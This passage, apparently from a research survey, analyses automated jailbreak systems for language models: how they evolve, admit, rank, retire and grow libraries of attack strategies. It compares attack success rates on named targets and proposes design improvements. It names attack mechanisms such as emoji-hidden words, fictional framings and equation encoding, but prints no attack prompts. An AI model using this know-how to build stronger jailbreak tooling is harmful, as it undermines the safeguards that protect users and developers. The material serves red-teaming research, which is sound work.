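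To choose parents for a combination, the system rates every entry by how well its offspring perform. For entry i, it uses the distribution

θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + Σ R(c), 1 + Σ (1 − R(c))).

The sums cover all tested offspring c of entry i, and R(c) is c's average ASR across the four targets, from 0 to 1. A Beta(a, b) distribution covers values between 0 and 1, has a mean of a/(a + b), and narrows as a and b grow. An entry with no offspring has Beta(1, 1), under which all values are equally likely. The system samples parents according to these distributions, so it picks entries with strong offspring more often but still tries others.

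One of the 47 methods, h4rm3l, shows why this can be useful. The original version succeeded on only 23.5% of attempts in the development tests, but the system used h4rm3l in seven of its 15 combinations, with R values between 0.905 and 1. These values add to 6.68, which gives Beta(7.68, 1.32) and a mean of about 0.85. If h4rm3l had been rated only by its original performance, it would have had little chance of becoming a parent.

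However, the formula credits both parents with their offspring's full ASR, whichever parent was responsible. One of h4rm3l's offspring scored 97%, but the other parent already scored 95% on its own. The formula counts this as an excellent result for h4rm3l, although the combination added only two points. Counting the improvement over the better parent instead of the raw ASR would be fairer.

RedDarwin adds a candidate to the library only if its average attack success rate (ASR) is higher than that of the entries it is compared with. It compares a revision with the original entry, a combination with the entries it combines, and a new invention with related entries in the library. RedDarwin discards candidates that fail but keeps their test records in a history that the agent can consult later.

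| Source of candidate | Tested | Kept | Mean ASR of all tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of one entry | 47 | 44 | 47.3% |
| Combination of two entries | 15 | 13 | 84.0% |
| New invention | 10 | 8 | 83.2% |

Revision raised the mean attack success rate of the 47 methods from 18.8% to 47.3%. Three of them got worse, including AutoDAN-Turbo, which fell from 13.5% to 2.5%.

The average gains varied widely between targets. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mean rose from 39% to 71%, but on GPT-5.6 Luna it rose only from 5% to 13%, and five entries accounted for nearly two thirds of the successes there. Of the 44 improved methods, 16 did worse on at least one target. The revised PAIR, for example, gained 20 points on DeepSeek but fell to zero on both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna. Replacing the old version with the new one would improve the attack on average but make it useless against those two models.

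### Does a mechanism outlive its attack?

RedDarwin is based on the claim that an attack can stop working while its mechanism stays useful. The clearest example is an attack that hides words behind emoji. The original succeeded on 0.5% of attempts, and a revision that kept the emoji but rebuilt the rest succeeded on 60.5%.

In another example, a candidate combined the emoji attack with a second method and scored 36.5%, 24 points below its better parent. The system discarded it, but the agent later reused its way of encoding text in two other combinations. One scored 82.5%, and the other succeeded on every goal against all four targets.

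These cases show that an old mechanism can be part of a successful attack, but not that it caused the success, because the agent added many new parts at the same time, often the same ones. *RedDarwin* breaks the 65 retained entries into their components and finds that one technique for making the target restore concealed text appears in 35 of them. Several others appear in about 20 each. If these shared parts account for most of the success, the original attack may matter very little.

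The new inventions give some reason to suspect this. They had no assigned parent, yet they averaged 83.2%, about the same as the combinations and far above the revisions. The comparison is imperfect because the agent could still draw on the library and its history when inventing attacks, and because revisions had to preserve the central idea of attacks that were often weak. A proper test would add the shared components to a plain request, without any published attack, and then add the old mechanism separately. Until someone runs that test, the claim is plausible for a few attacks and unproven for most of the 47.

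All these development figures are also likely too high, because they come from the same goals and targets that guided the revisions and decided which entries to keep. The system later ran 11 of its best evolved entries on 50 StrongREJECT goals not used in development. On the same four targets, their average ASR fell from 91.8% to 85.0%. Five of the best original attacks also fell, from 50.2% to 39.2%, so harder goals may explain much of the drop. The evolved entries' improvement clearly extends beyond the development goals, and they kept a smaller advantage on three models not used in development.

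The judge also slightly overcounted successes. In a sample of 100 responses, it counted 47, while two human annotators counted 42 and 45. The difference is much too small to explain the overall improvement, but it could affect close decisions about individual entries.

### Three ways to admit an entry

AutoRedTeamer tests whether a candidate attack works often enough, RedDarwin tests whether it outperforms its parents or another reference, and *JailbreakSkill* tests whether it achieves at least one goal that the library couldn't, so the same attack can pass one test and fail another.

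| System | Admission test | What it wrongly lets in | What it wrongly keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | ASR of at least 30% | Duplicates of attacks that already work | Attacks that solve a few unusually hard goals |
| RedDarwin | Higher average ASR than a parent or other reference | Tiny gains due to chance, and weak offspring of weaker parents | Good attacks with even better parents |
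| JailbreakSkill | One newly solved goal | A single lucky success or judging error | Reliable alternatives to existing entries |

An absolute threshold is easy to understand, but it doesn't depend on what the library already contains, so ten versions of the same attack could all pass. The threshold also gets harder to meet as targets improve. PAIR, ArtPrompt and Pliny's prompt all scored well below 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so AutoRedTeamer's test would have rejected them if it had used Claude as the target. Yet a library that began with these attacks reached 28% on Claude, the best result of any method in the comparison.

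Comparing an entry with its parent adjusts to the target's difficulty, which makes the comparison more useful against strong models, but it doesn't show whether the entry is good in absolute terms. Eleven of RedDarwin's 44 successful revisions had an average ASR below 30%, while the system rejected a combination that scored 65% because one of its parents scored 71.5%.

RedDarwin also doesn't require a minimum improvement. It accepted one combination with an ASR of 92.0% when the better parent had 91.5%. With 50 goals and four targets, that is one extra success in 200 attempts. A candidate that is no better than its parent would pass nearly half the time by chance, and more often if the agent keeps revising and testing it on the same goals. In a separate experiment, RedDarwin put four attacks through four rounds of revision. Three kept improving after the first round, but a later version of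 the fourth was worse than an earlier one, so it makes sense to test every version rather than assume the newest is best.

JailbreakSkill's test is the only one of the three that directly measures what a candidate adds to the library. It can admit an attack that works on only 2% of goals if one of those goals was still unsolved. Its drawbacks are a high risk of false successes, as the previous section explained, and a lack of backups. JailbreakSkill would never add a newly published attack that solves 90% of the goals if all of those goals were already solved, because it tests candidates only on unsolved goals. If the developer then blocks the existing entries, the library has no replacement ready.

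A better test would combine these questions by requiring repeated success on goals that the agent hadn't used to develop the candidate, recording which of those goals no other entry solves, and reporting results for each target separately instead of averaging them. It could then admit an attack specifically as a backup or a specialist. Even this test would miss an attack that fails on every current model but would work on a later one. Keeping a record of rejected candidates, as RedDarwin does, at least allows their parts to be reused.

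## How does a library keep old strategies usable as new ones arrive?

After an entry passes the admission test, the system still has to determine how often to use it, when to stop using it, and whether to try it again later. The simplest policy is to keep every entry and rely on search to find the useful ones. Storage costs almost nothing, but useless entries can crowd useful ones out of the search results.

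*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared ways of adding and deleting memories in three agents, none of which did red-teaming. The agents tended to repeat what they had done in the memories they retrieved, so errors in old memories led to new errors. Some memories of apparently correct work also misled the agents on later tasks. Adding memories selectively and deleting them regularly improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over the baseline policies, and also helped when the tasks changed over time or memory was limited.

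Near-duplicates also distort the success records. Suppose an attack works on 20% of attempts. If the library holds it as one entry with 30 recorded attempts, a measured success rate of 60% or more is practically impossible. If the library instead holds six reworded copies with five attempts each, there is about a 30% chance that at least one copy reaches that rate by succeeding three or more times. The system would then favour that copy, although it is no better than the other five.

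In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid crowding the library by keeping one short guide instead of many entries. Their agent condenses its past attacks into the guide and keeps a change only if it improves results on a validation set, a group of cases reserved for that check. They argue that retrieving whole past attacks can mislead an attacker, partly because the logs don't show which of several tools made an attack work. The check keeps out many bad lessons, but if a developer replaces the target used for validation, all the accepted changes rest on results from the old one.

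### Four states for an entry

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoAttack, a system that keeps many entries but rarely uses most of them until they have a good record.

MemoAttack begins without a library. It runs a tree search like TAP's until it has succeeded on 50 goals, and a language model then turns the prompt changes that helped into the first entries. The system scores each change by the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that it covers. A rise from 7.5 to 9 out of 10 covers 60% and a rise from 1 to 6.5 covers 61%, so they count about equally, unlike in AutoDAN-Turbo. The system keeps a change only if it covers at least 15% of the distance and came from a goal the search eventually achieved.

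From then on, the system chooses at each step whether to reuse an entry, mutate one or invent a new one, with default probabilities of about 37%, 32% and 31%. It adjusts these probabilities when, for example, the search stalls. After each attempt, the attacker reports which entries it used, and the system updates only those records, so an entry named by mistake gets the credit.

Every entry is in one of four states.

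| State | How an entry gets there | How the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The system has just invented it or mutated it from another entry | In occasional trials, but not as a parent for mutations |
| Active | It came from the initial 50 successes, or it did well as a candidate | In regular attacks and as a parent |
| Retired | Its results are weak or getting worse | In rare trials, with a lower ranking |
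| Eliminated | It failed as a candidate, or kept failing after retirement | Never |

A retired entry that does well in a trial becomes active again, which can correct an outdated record of failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the transitions without giving numerical thresholds, and they didn't test how much the results depend on the thresholds or on the library's capacity.

The library has a fixed capacity. When it is full, the system first rejects weak candidates, retires weak active entries that have had enough trials, and eliminates old retired ones. It deletes entries only after these steps, starting with those already out of use.

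MemoAttack also checks each new entry for duplicates. An existing entry matches if it has the same name or if the cosine similarity between the two entries' embeddings is at least 0.92, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. If the existing entry is a candidate or active, the system keeps it and adds later results to its record. If it is retired or eliminated, the system may create a new entry linked to it, which gives an old strategy a second way to return to use.

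A similarity threshold doesn't measure whether two similar texts work on the same targets. *Agent Against Agent* instead has a language model read the logs and compare each successful attack with the library. If an existing entry already covers the attack, the model adds it as an example. If an entry covers it only partly, the model widens the entry's stated scope and template. If no entry describes the method, the model writes a new one. Widening keeps the library small, but like any merging, it can lose useful detail. It also leaves the entry with a success record for the old text, which no longer exists.

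### What the lifecycle did in practice

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report counts from a MemoAttack log that covers 232 goals on one target. Of the 476 state changes in the log, 80 made a candidate active, 354 rejected a candidate, and 42 retired an entry. These account for all the changes, so no retired entry returned to active use. That isn't surprising, since the target never changed, but it means the log provides no evidence about reactivation, the part of the lifecycle most relevant here.

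MemoAttack also deleted 602 entries. Only 396 had entered the retired or eliminated states, so at least 206 deletions seem to have bypassed the lifecycle. For those entries, the system may have worked more like an ordinary store that discards items when it is full.

Of the 730 entries with any recorded use, 534 were used exactly once. About 21% of all logged uses succeeded. An entry that works 40% of the time, nearly twice the average, still fails a single trial 60% of the time, so the system probably lost many good entries this way. The loss matters less if the attacker can easily invent the same method again.

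A low average success rate doesn't always justify removing an entry. *JailbreakSkill* tried each of its 16 starting entries once on every HarmBench goal. On average across target models, 10.8 of the 16 entries solved at least one goal that no other entry solved. Some of those successes were probably luck, but a system that kept only the entries with the best averages would lose the ones that weren't.

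The successes were also concentrated in one family of entries. A single fictional framing and its descendants, 167 entries in all, produced 169 of the 294 recorded successes. If a developer trained the target to refuse that framing, more than half of the library's past successes could become irrelevant at once. MemoAttack lowers the ranking of overused entries individually, so a large family can still dominate.

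### Choosing between a proven entry and a new one

If a system always picks the entry with the best record, it never tests whether a newer one is better, but trying every entry equally wastes most of its query budget. MemoAttack and JailbreakSkill use different formulas to handle this trade-off.

MemoAttack keeps two records for each entry, because some attacks get past a refusal without getting a full answer. One record counts attempts that made progress, and the other counts full successes. Each record defines a Beta distribution, which RedDarwin also uses to choose parents. To rank entry m, the system draws a random value from each distribution and combines them:

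θ_prog ~ Beta(α_prog, β_prog)

θ_succ ~ Beta(α_succ, β_succ)

U(m) = 0.55 θ_prog + 0.45 θ_succ

Here α_prog goes up with each attempt that makes progress, and β_prog goes up with each attempt that doesn't. α_succ and β_succ do the same for full success. The draws θ_prog and θ_succ are plausible values for the entry's rates of progress and full success, and U(m) is their weighted average. An invented entry starts with all four parameters at 1, like a RedDarwin entry with no offspring. A mutated entry also gets a reduced share of its parent's record.

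This method is called Thompson sampling. The most successful entry in MemoAttack's log had 73 uses, with 48 progress events and 48 successes, so its draws cluster around 0.66. I calculate from these counts that an untested entry would draw a higher value about 24% of the time. As an entry is used more, its draws vary less, and the system increasingly chooses by performance.

The final ranking adjusts this score for the current situation:

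U(m | x) = U(m) + B(x, m) − λ I(m)

Here x is the state of the search, including the goal, the latest response and its score. B(x, m) is a weighted sum of seven features. It is higher for entries that match the goal, have done well recently or are new, and repetition and overuse lower it. I(m) is 1 for a retired entry and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for being retired.

Recording progress separately from success probably added little. The log has 331 progress events and 294 successes, and the two counts are almost identical for the top five entries. The distinction might matter more on a target that often gives partial answers.

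JailbreakSkill uses an upper confidence bound, which is a deliberately optimistic estimate of how well an entry works. For entry j and risk category r, *JailbreakSkill* gives the formula

UCB(j, r) = z̄(j, r) + β √(log N(r) / n(j, r)).

The first term, z̄(j, r), is the entry's average judge score on goals in that category. The count n(j, r) is the number of recorded attempts with that entry in the category, and N(r) is the total across all entries. The constant β, set to 0.45, controls how much the system favours entries with few attempts. It is unrelated to the Beta distributions in MemoAttack.

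Suppose judge scores run from 0 to 1 and a category has 100 recorded attempts. An entry that averages 0.60 over 40 attempts gets 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. Another entry averages 0.30 over four attempts and gets 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78, so it is tried first. If it then scores zero, its average falls to 0.24 and its total to 0.67, and the entry with the 0.60 average moves ahead.

The system ranks entries with no attempts in a category first. It recalculates the ranking after every attempt and uses each entry at most once per goal. Unlike MemoAttack, it always produces the same order from the same records, which makes its choices easier to check. It also keeps separate records for each risk category, so success on one kind of goal doesn't inflate an entry's ranking on another, but each record contains fewer attempts.

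### Is unmanaged growth worse than no growth?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the parts of MemoAttack on Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, by removing one part at a time. Every version attacked the same 150 AdvBench goals with up to 80 attempts per goal. Each generated prompt counted as an attempt, even if a filter rejected it before it reached the target.

| Version | Goals achieved | ASR | Average attempts per success |
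|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 140 | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No library | 108 | 72.0% | 25.4 |
| Random choice of entries | 118 | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No new entries | 129 | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| No lifecycle | 123 | 82.0% | 21.2 |

When the system chose entries at random, the library added only ten successes over using no library. Ranking the entries added another 22. A large library is evidently of limited use if the system can't pick the right entry.

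In the last two rows, the version without a lifecycle kept adding entries but achieved six fewer goals than the version that added none. If the difference is real, new entries did more harm than good unless something limited their use.

The statistical tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't settle this because they compare each reduced version only with the full system, not with the other reduced versions. Each test runs both versions on the same goals and counts only the goals where one succeeded and the other failed. Every reduced version did significantly worse than the full system, with p-values of 0.0034 or lower.

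The version without new entries achieved six more goals than the version without a lifecycle, a gap that could easily be chance. The published counts limit what the missing comparison between the two could show. In the case most favourable to a real difference, the first version achieved eight goals that the second missed and missed two that the second achieved, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. In the least favourable case, the split is 21 to 15 and the p-value is about 0.4.

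The gap was larger early in the search. Within 20 attempts per goal, the version without new entries had achieved 75 goals and the version without a lifecycle had achieved 58. This is somewhat better evidence that unmanaged growth slows the search, though 20 attempts is only one of many possible cutoffs. There is stronger evidence that new entries helped when the lifecycle managed them (140 goals against 129), and no sign that they helped without it.

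MemoAttack's ranking rule probably explains this. It gives each newly invented entry an estimated success rate of 50%, but only about 21% of uses succeeded. New entries therefore look better than they are, and the ranking adds a bonus for being new. Even without that bonus, one untested entry has about a 24% chance of outranking the most successful entry, and if ten untested entries compete, the chance that at least one outranks it is above 90%. The lifecycle limits this by admitting candidates only to occasional trials. Starting new entries at a more realistic success rate might achieve some of the same benefit with a simpler system.

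### Sorting entries by a single score

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, use a simpler system, which they presented at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. ASTRA sorts entries into three tiers by the judge's score for the attempt that produced them:

| Tier | Score out of 10 | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10 | A method, instructions and an example |
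| Promising | Above 5 but below 10 | A method, its weaknesses and suggested improvements |
| Ineffective | 5 or below | An explanation of the failure and what to avoid |

The library starts empty, and the system adds an entry after every attempt. The system searches the library by goal, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo searches by the target's response. For each new goal, it finds the three entries with the most similar goals in each tier and gives all nine to the attacker, with instructions to build on the effective entries, improve the promising ones and avoid the ineffective ones.

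ASTRA averaged an 80.6% attack success rate across eight targets on HarmBench, with ten attempts per goal, against 60.0% for the next-best method. But an older method, ReNeLLM, did better on Llama-3-8B, reaching 68.0% to ASTRA's 54.5%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system and averaged the results over five of the targets.

| Version | ASR | Average calls per success |
|---|---|---|
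| Full system | 71.9% | 2.9 |
| No effective tier | 58.6% | 3.6 |
| No promising tier | 65.3% | 3.3 |
| No ineffective tier | 65.4% | 3.1 |
| No retrieval | 48.5% | 3.9 |
| Success or failure instead of scores | 62.1% | 3.5 |
| Raw logs instead of written entries | 61.7% | 3.9 |

Removing the ineffective tier lowered the success rate by 6.5 points, or about 130 successes across the 2,000 combinations of goal and target. That drop is too large to put down to chance, so records of failure seem to be useful. But removing any tier may have left the attacker with six entries instead of nine, and in a separate test the success rate rose with the number of entries retrieved. A fairer test would replace the missing entries with more from the other tiers.

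ASTRA's tiers are much less flexible than MemoAttack's states. A single score places each entry in a tier, and in the procedure Liu, Chen and colleagues describe, later results don't move it. A method that works half the time has a 50% chance of missing the effective tier on its first attempt. Because the system writes an entry after every attempt, the same method can also end up in several tiers, and the attacker may receive advice both to use it and to avoid it.

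The ineffective tier is a particular problem when the target changes, because it lists methods for the attacker to avoid and some of them may now work. MemoAttack at least retries retired entries occasionally.

ASTRA shows that a library can remain useful when the attacker model changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues built the library with GLM-4.5 and then gave it, unchanged, to other attackers. The average success rate on the same five targets was 71.9% with GLM-4.5, about 65% with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and 55% with Gemini 2 Flash. The comparison doesn't include the new attackers without the library, so it doesn't show how much the library contributed.

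### Old counts and new targets

The formulas in MemoAttack and JailbreakSkill treat an entry's success rate as fixed, so an attempt from last year counts as much as one from today. This is reasonable while the target stays the same, but a new target can change every success rate at once. In a simulation with changing success rates, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) found that standard Thompson sampling became less effective over time, while a version that gave less weight to old results continued to perform reasonably well.

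Suppose an entry has 90 successes and 10 failures, and the system starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). The entry's distribution is then Beta(91, 11), and its estimated success rate is 91/102, or 89%. A new version of the target then blocks the attack completely. After k straight failures, the estimate is 91/(102 + k), which doesn't fall below one half until k = 81. At ten calls per goal, that takes more than eight goals. A simple average, like the one in JailbreakSkill's formula, would start at 0.9 and also take 81 failures to fall below one half.

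The system would usually switch to another entry before then. For example, an entry with a steady estimate of 70% would overtake the failing one after 29 failures. MemoAttack's bonus for recent success and its retirement rule should make the switch happen even sooner, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues evaluated each target separately, so they didn't test either on a change of target.

Old failures are harder to correct, because the system rarely tries an entry with a bad record. In JailbreakSkill's formula, the bonus grows so slowly that an entry that averaged 0.1 over ten attempts would need more than 50 million further attempts in its category to overtake a well-tested entry at 0.7. JailbreakSkill limits this problem by trying up to ten of its 16 starting entries on each difficult goal. But in a library of several hundred entries, most of those with bad records would never be tried again.

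One remedy, used in bandit problems (repeated choices between options with unknown rewards), is to give old evidence less weight over time. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) describes a version of Thompson sampling that multiplies each option's counts of past successes and failures by a number slightly below 1 before each new trial. An unused option's estimate stays almost the same at first, but its uncertainty grows, so the system becomes more likely to try the option again. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) uses the same idea with normal distributions and limits how uncertain an unused option's estimate can become.

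If the multiplier is 0.95 in the example above, the counts after k straight failures are

successes = 90 × 0.95^k

failures = 10 × 0.95^k + 20(1 − 0.95^k).

The last term is the discounted sum of the new failures. The estimate falls below one half when failures outnumber successes, which happens once 0.95^k is below 0.2. This takes 32 failures instead of 81. If the system had been discounting all along with a steady success rate of 90%, the counts would have settled at about 18 successes and 2 failures, and 12 straight failures would be enough.

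Discounting also erases records that are still correct. A developer may keep an old model in service after releasing a new one, and a red team may need to test both. After 100 trials on the new model, the old record has less than 1% of its original weight. If the system hasn't used the entry during those trials, the estimate for that entry falls from 89% to about 59%, close to the 50% of an untested entry. The library still has the entry's text but has lost most of the evidence that it works on the old model.

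Separate records for each target avoid this, because failures on a new model leave the old model's record unchanged. The red team can return to that record at any time. But every entry starts with no record on a new target. Five trials for each of the 73 entries in AutoDAN-Turbo's larger library would take 365 calls. Also splitting the records by risk category, as JailbreakSkill does, would multiply the number of trials needed.

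A compromise is to start each entry's record on a new target with a small fraction of its old record. If the entry with 90 successes and 10 failures starts with 9 and 1, its estimated success rate is 83%, so the system will try it early. If the attack no longer works, nine straight failures bring the estimate below one half. The full record for the old target stays intact. MemoAttack does something similar when a mutated entry inherits part of its parent's record, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave adapting the library to different targets for future work.

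Developers can also change a model without changing its name, so the system may fail to start a new record. Mildly discounting older results within each target's record would help. Lifecycle states should also be separate for each target, since an entry that should be retired for one model may still be the best attack on another. The system could then delete an entry only if it has failed on every target the red team still tests, and give retired entries a few trials whenever a new version appears.

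## Does a larger library succeed more often?

A new entry doesn't stop the old ones from working, so a growing library should be able to solve at least as many goals as before. But an attacker has a limited number of calls per goal, so trying one entry leaves fewer calls for the others. Whether growth helps therefore depends on how we measure success.

Coverage is the share of goals that at least one entry can solve, however long it takes to find that entry. The ASR is the share of goals that the system solves within its query budget. If a system tries each stored entry at most once and does nothing else, its ASR can't exceed its coverage.

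### Three entries, ten goals

Suppose a library has three entries, a test set has ten goals, and an entry always gives the same result on the same goal. Entry A solves goals 1 to 5, B solves 4 to 7, and C solves 6 to 8. Together they solve goals 1 to 8, so coverage is 80%. If each goal gets one call, using an entry chosen at random, the expected ASR is the average of the three individual success rates, (50% + 40% + 30%) / 3 = 40%.

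Adding entry D, which solves only goals 1 and 2, leaves coverage at 80% because entry A already solves both, but it lowers the expected ASR from one random draw to 35%. The drop is smaller with more calls.

| Calls per goal | Library of A, B and C | Library of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |

The extra entry is not a disadvantage if the budget is large enough to try the whole library or if the system can always pick the right entry. In the second case, one call per goal reaches 80% with either library.

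An entry can raise coverage and lower the ASR at the same time. If the fourth entry solved only goal 9, coverage would rise to 90%, but one random draw would succeed just 32.5% of the time. With a single call, a new entry raises the ASR of random selection only if its success rate is above the library's average.

Doubling a library with entries of the same kind does not raise the expected ASR within ten calls if the system selects entries at random. Suppose a smaller library consists of 50 entries picked at random from a library of 100. Ten entries drawn at random from the 50 are as random a sample as ten drawn directly from the 100, so the expected ASR is the same. Within a fixed budget, a larger library helps only if the system chooses better than chance, or if the new entries are better than the old ones or work on different goals.

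### Finding the right entry

*JailbreakSkill* measured coverage by running each of the 16 starting entries once on every AdvBench and HarmBench goal against eight target models. The best single entry solved 54.0% of the goals, and at least one of the 16 solved 72.6%. The gap was wider on HarmBench (24.0 percentage points) than on AdvBench (14.5 points).

The 54.0% figure for the best single entry overstates what a tester could achieve with one entry, because the best entry was chosen in hindsight for each target and test set. A tester who had to choose one entry in advance for all targets would have averaged at most 42.1%, the result for EquaCode, which presents the goal as an equation to solve.

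Variety doesn't explain the whole gap, however. The best entry had one try per goal, while the full library had 16, and 16 tries with the best entry would also have solved more goals than one try did. Eleven of the entries use a language model to rewrite the goal, so running one of them again could produce a different prompt, which might succeed where the first one failed.

The comparison of ranked with random selection avoids this problem because both versions had the same 16 entries and at most ten calls per goal. Only the order of the entries differed. The ranked version used the upper confidence bound from the previous section. The average number of calls counts each failed goal as ten calls.

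| | AdvBench ASR | AdvBench calls | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.9% | 5.98 | 60.7% | 6.24 |
| Ranked order | 72.0% | 4.14 | 68.1% | 4.63 |

Across both test sets, weighted by the number of goals, random order solved about 63% of goals and ranked order about 70%. The most these entries could solve with one try each was about 73%, so ranking closed roughly three quarters of the gap between random order and that maximum.

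Ranking matters most for goals that few entries can solve. If only one of the 16 entries works for a goal, ten random draws have a 10/16 (62.5%) chance of including it. The chance of including at least one working entry rises to 87.5% if two entries work and 96.4% if three do. In a library of 100 entries with only one that works, ten random draws would include it 10% of the time.

The results on individual targets fit this explanation. MAGIC-14B was safety-trained against an automated attacker. On AdvBench, ranking raised the ASR against it from 71.3% to 95.6% and cut the average number of calls from 6.43 to 1.48. One or two entries probably worked for nearly every goal, and ranking quickly moved them to the front. Against Llama-3.3-70B, random order reached 98.0%, presumably because many entries worked, and ranking added only one percentage point.

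With random ordering, ten draws succeed if at least one of the ten entries works, so their average success rate equals the average coverage of a library of ten random entries. Ten entries covered about 63% of the goals, and all 16 covered about 73%. The first ten added an average of 6.3 points each, and the last six added 1.7 points each.

This comparison varies almost nothing but library size, because the ten-entry libraries are subsets of the same 16 entries and are tested on the same goals and targets. But it measures coverage, so the larger library also had more tries.

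Attack methods with a library don't always beat those without one. *JailbreakSkill* also tested TAP, which has no library, with the same ten-call budget. JailbreakSkill's ranked library beat TAP by 13.5 points on HarmBench but by only 1.1 points on AdvBench. AutoDAN-Turbo, which also has a library, reached 33.6% on AdvBench and 29.6% on HarmBench, far below TAP on both.

JailbreakSkill's three worst AdvBench results were against Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and a method without a library did better on each. TAP beat it by 73.5% to 64.4% on Gemini and by 66.5% to 41.9% on Claude, and PAIR beat it by 29.4% to 13.9% on GPT-5.4. Better ranking can't help when no stored entry can achieve the goal. PAIR and TAP keep rewriting their prompts in response to refusals, so they aren't limited to what a library contains.

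### When does a library grow?

AutoDAN-Turbo provides the most detailed record of a library growing after it was first built. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 entries with Llama-2-7B as both attacker and target. They then paired each of seven attacker models with each of seven targets and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench twice per pair, first with the library frozen and then after the system had added entries from its new attack logs.

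The table averages the results over the seven targets.

| Attacker | ASR with the frozen library | ASR after further learning | Entries after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (original) | 37.5% | 37.4% | 21.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.7% | 42.8% | 25.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 41.5% | 43.6% | 25.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.3% | 50.4% | 29.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 49.7% | 51.6% | 31.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 48.9% | 51.1% | 28.6 |
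| Gemini Pro | 49.1% | 52.0% | 31.6 |

With the original attacker, the library stayed at 21 entries on all seven targets, six of which were new, and the ASR barely changed. With a different attacker, the library grew on every target, including the original Llama-2-7B.

Over the 42 combinations with a changed attacker, the library grew from 21 to 28.6 entries on average, and the ASR rose by 2.2 points, or about nine of HarmBench's 400 goals. The ASR rose in all 42 combinations. They share goals, targets and attackers, so they aren't independent tests, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. The original attacker is a rough control, because it went through the same procedure but added no entries, and its ASR didn't rise.

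However, adding more entries didn't produce larger gains. Llama-2-13B added about four entries and gained 2.1 points, while Llama-3-70B added about ten and gained 1.9. The largest gain was 4.9 points, when Llama-2-13B attacked Llama-3-8B and added only four entries. The library grew most when Gemini Pro attacked Llama-2-7B, adding 14 entries and gaining 2.6 points. Across all 42 combinations, the correlation between entries added and points gained is about zero.

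One possible reason is that the number of entries is a poor measure of how much the library contains. If the attacker also wrote the entries here, as in AutoDAN-Turbo's main experiments, a new attacker may have stored some existing methods again under new names, which would raise the count without adding anything useful.

Changing the attacker raised the average ASR much more than adding entries did. With the same frozen 21 entries, replacing Llama-2-7B with another attacker raised it from 37.5% to 46.4%, about four times the later gain from learning. This doesn't show that the library helped the new attackers, because some of them would probably have outperformed Llama-2-7B even without a library.

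The frozen library also worked on targets other than Llama-2-7B, the one it came from. With the original attacker, the ASR was 27.5% on Llama-2-7B and between 31.8% and 48.0% on the other six targets. Llama-2-7B was harder to attack for the other attackers too, so the higher rates don't show that entries work better on new targets than on old ones.

If AutoDAN-Turbo's library grows only when something new comes in, adding published attacks should have the same effect as adding a new attacker. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding seven human-made strategies from academic papers, either at the start, when the library was empty, or after the system had gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy. The results with Llama-3-70B as the attacker are below, with the number of library entries in brackets.

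| Target | No human-made strategies | Added at the start | Added after 3,000 iterations without a new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% (56) | 90.2% (63) | 93.4% (70) |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.3% (56) | 36.3% (63) | 39.4% (69) |

Adding the seven human-written strategies at the start raised the ASR by about two points. Adding them later raised it by about five and left the library with 13 or 14 more entries, so the system had apparently used them to develop six or seven others. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the full library, which offers more existing strategies to combine with the new ones. More running time is an unlikely explanation, since the previous 3,000 iterations hadn't added anything.

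The results with Gemma-7B as the attacker are less clear. On Llama-2-7B, late injection raised the ASR from 36.6% to 40.8%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the ASR appears to have risen from 73.8% to 81.9%, but the main results in the same paper give 83.8% without injection. If 83.8% is correct, the human-made strategies didn't raise the ASR on this target and may have lowered it slightly.

Running an old attacker against a new target may not add anything to a red team's library. Llama-2-7B was a small and fairly weak attacker, so a stronger one might find more new attacks. But if the entry count stops rising, the target may still have weaknesses that the attacker can't find.

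### More entries or more attempts?

*JailbreakSkill* reports the largest gains from library growth, at 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 points on HarmBench, averaged over five targets. These gains are the difference between the success rate within 30 calls and the success rate within ten.

The same experiments tested four other methods with both budgets. The table gives their average ASR on the same five targets. ReNeLLM uses a fixed procedure that rewrites a goal and nests it inside another task.

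| Method | AdvBench, 10 calls | AdvBench, 30 calls | Gain | HarmBench, 10 calls | HarmBench, 30 calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.3 | 33.2% | 43.5% | 10.3 |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 12.3 | 39.8% | 51.1% | 11.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 16.4 | 45.7% | 63.5% | 17.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% | 52.5% | 26.0 | 17.9% | 39.7% | 21.8 |
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 17.5 | 54.5% | 67.9% | 13.4 |

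Every method gained at least ten points from the larger budget. TAP gained 12.3 points on AdvBench and 11.3 on HarmBench without storing anything. JailbreakSkill would probably have gained something from the extra calls even without new entries, so those entries account for only part of its gains of 17.5 and 13.4 points.

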